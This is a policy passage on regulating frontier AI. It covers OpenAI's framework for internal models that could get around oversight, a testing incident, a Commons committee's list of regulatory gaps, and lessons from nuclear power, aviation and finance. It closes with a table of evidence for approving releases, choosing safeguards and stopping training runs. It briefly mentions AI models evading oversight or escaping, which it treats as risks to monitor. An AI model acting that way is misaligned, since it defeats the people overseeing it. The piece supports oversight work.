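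OpenAI (2026) published a single framework in May to meet both sets of requirements. The framework covers OpenAI's released models. It also covers models used internally in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight. Less than two months later, the company disclosed an incident that occurred during internal testing.

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before a release, nobody has to verify their claims independently, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement, so it has no guarantee of access before release, or that action will follow if it disagrees with a company.

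The committee also lists training, containment and internal use among the gaps. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the incidents of July 2026, because they happened during testing. The committee wants new legislation on known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, among other measures. It argues that no single approach would be enough.

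### Fixed limits and estimates in five industries

None of these rules requires proof that the worst outcomes cannot happen. But Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five industries combine fixed guarantees of that kind with probability estimates.

Three Mile Island shows why an industry might need both strategies. The fixed rules required a strong containment building but focused attention on a different kind of accident from the one that happened. The probability estimates drew attention to the kind that did happen, but the estimate of total risk was too uncertain to prove that the plant was safe.

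The comparison does not prove that the combination works equally well everywhere. Banks had capital requirements and elaborate risk models before the 2008 financial crisis. Touzet and colleagues themselves treat risk modelling as only part of the reason industries such as aviation became safer.

For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model scenarios, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for use. This would move the choice of limit from the developer to a public body. They also want more research into systems that engineers can verify, because the guarantees would still be missing.

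### Matching the evidence to the decision

A regulator or manager may have to approve a release, choose safeguards, set a threshold or stop a run. The table shows which evidence best informs each decision.

| Decision | Most useful evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | A safety case for this version and use, with an independent attempt to refute it | Months of expert work, partly repeated after each change |
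| Choose safeguards | A map of routes to harm, with rough weights | Wide expertise, and regular updates |
| Set a threshold | A public choice of tolerable risk, and a risk model that translates it into a measurable limit | Delay for some systems that would have been harmless |
| Stop a run | Live monitoring and limits fixed in advance | Computing power and false alarms |

Approval requires a conclusion about one system, so a safety case suits it better than a list of hazards. The person approving the system needs to see the assumptions and unanswered objections as well as the conclusion. The standard should be highest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies if the safety case later turns out to be wrong. The Commons committee calls such releases irreversible.

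Decision-makers need only a ranking of the risks to choose safeguards, as with the water tank's cut-offs. The Reactor Safety Study took 70 person-years, and its finding that small leaks mattered more than large ones would alone have justified that work. When the dangerous states are poorly mapped, a barrier that works however an accident develops is usually the better choice, provided it does not share a weakness with the other barriers.

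No test can determine how much risk is tolerable. The Commons committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide. A risk model can then turn that decision into a requirement. Suppose a regulator tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and the model predicts one serious attempt every 100 years. The safeguards may fail in at most one attempt in 100. If the analysts have missed as many attempts as they counted, the limit has to be one in 200. A capability threshold needs a similar margin for routes the analysts have missed.

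Stopping a run requires the least proof, because a pause is usually reversible. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and would prevent an escape that would cost $50 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.2 per cent. Staff who wait until they understand what the model is doing are waiting for more evidence than they need. OpenAI applies this reasoning in its guidelines, under which a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit.
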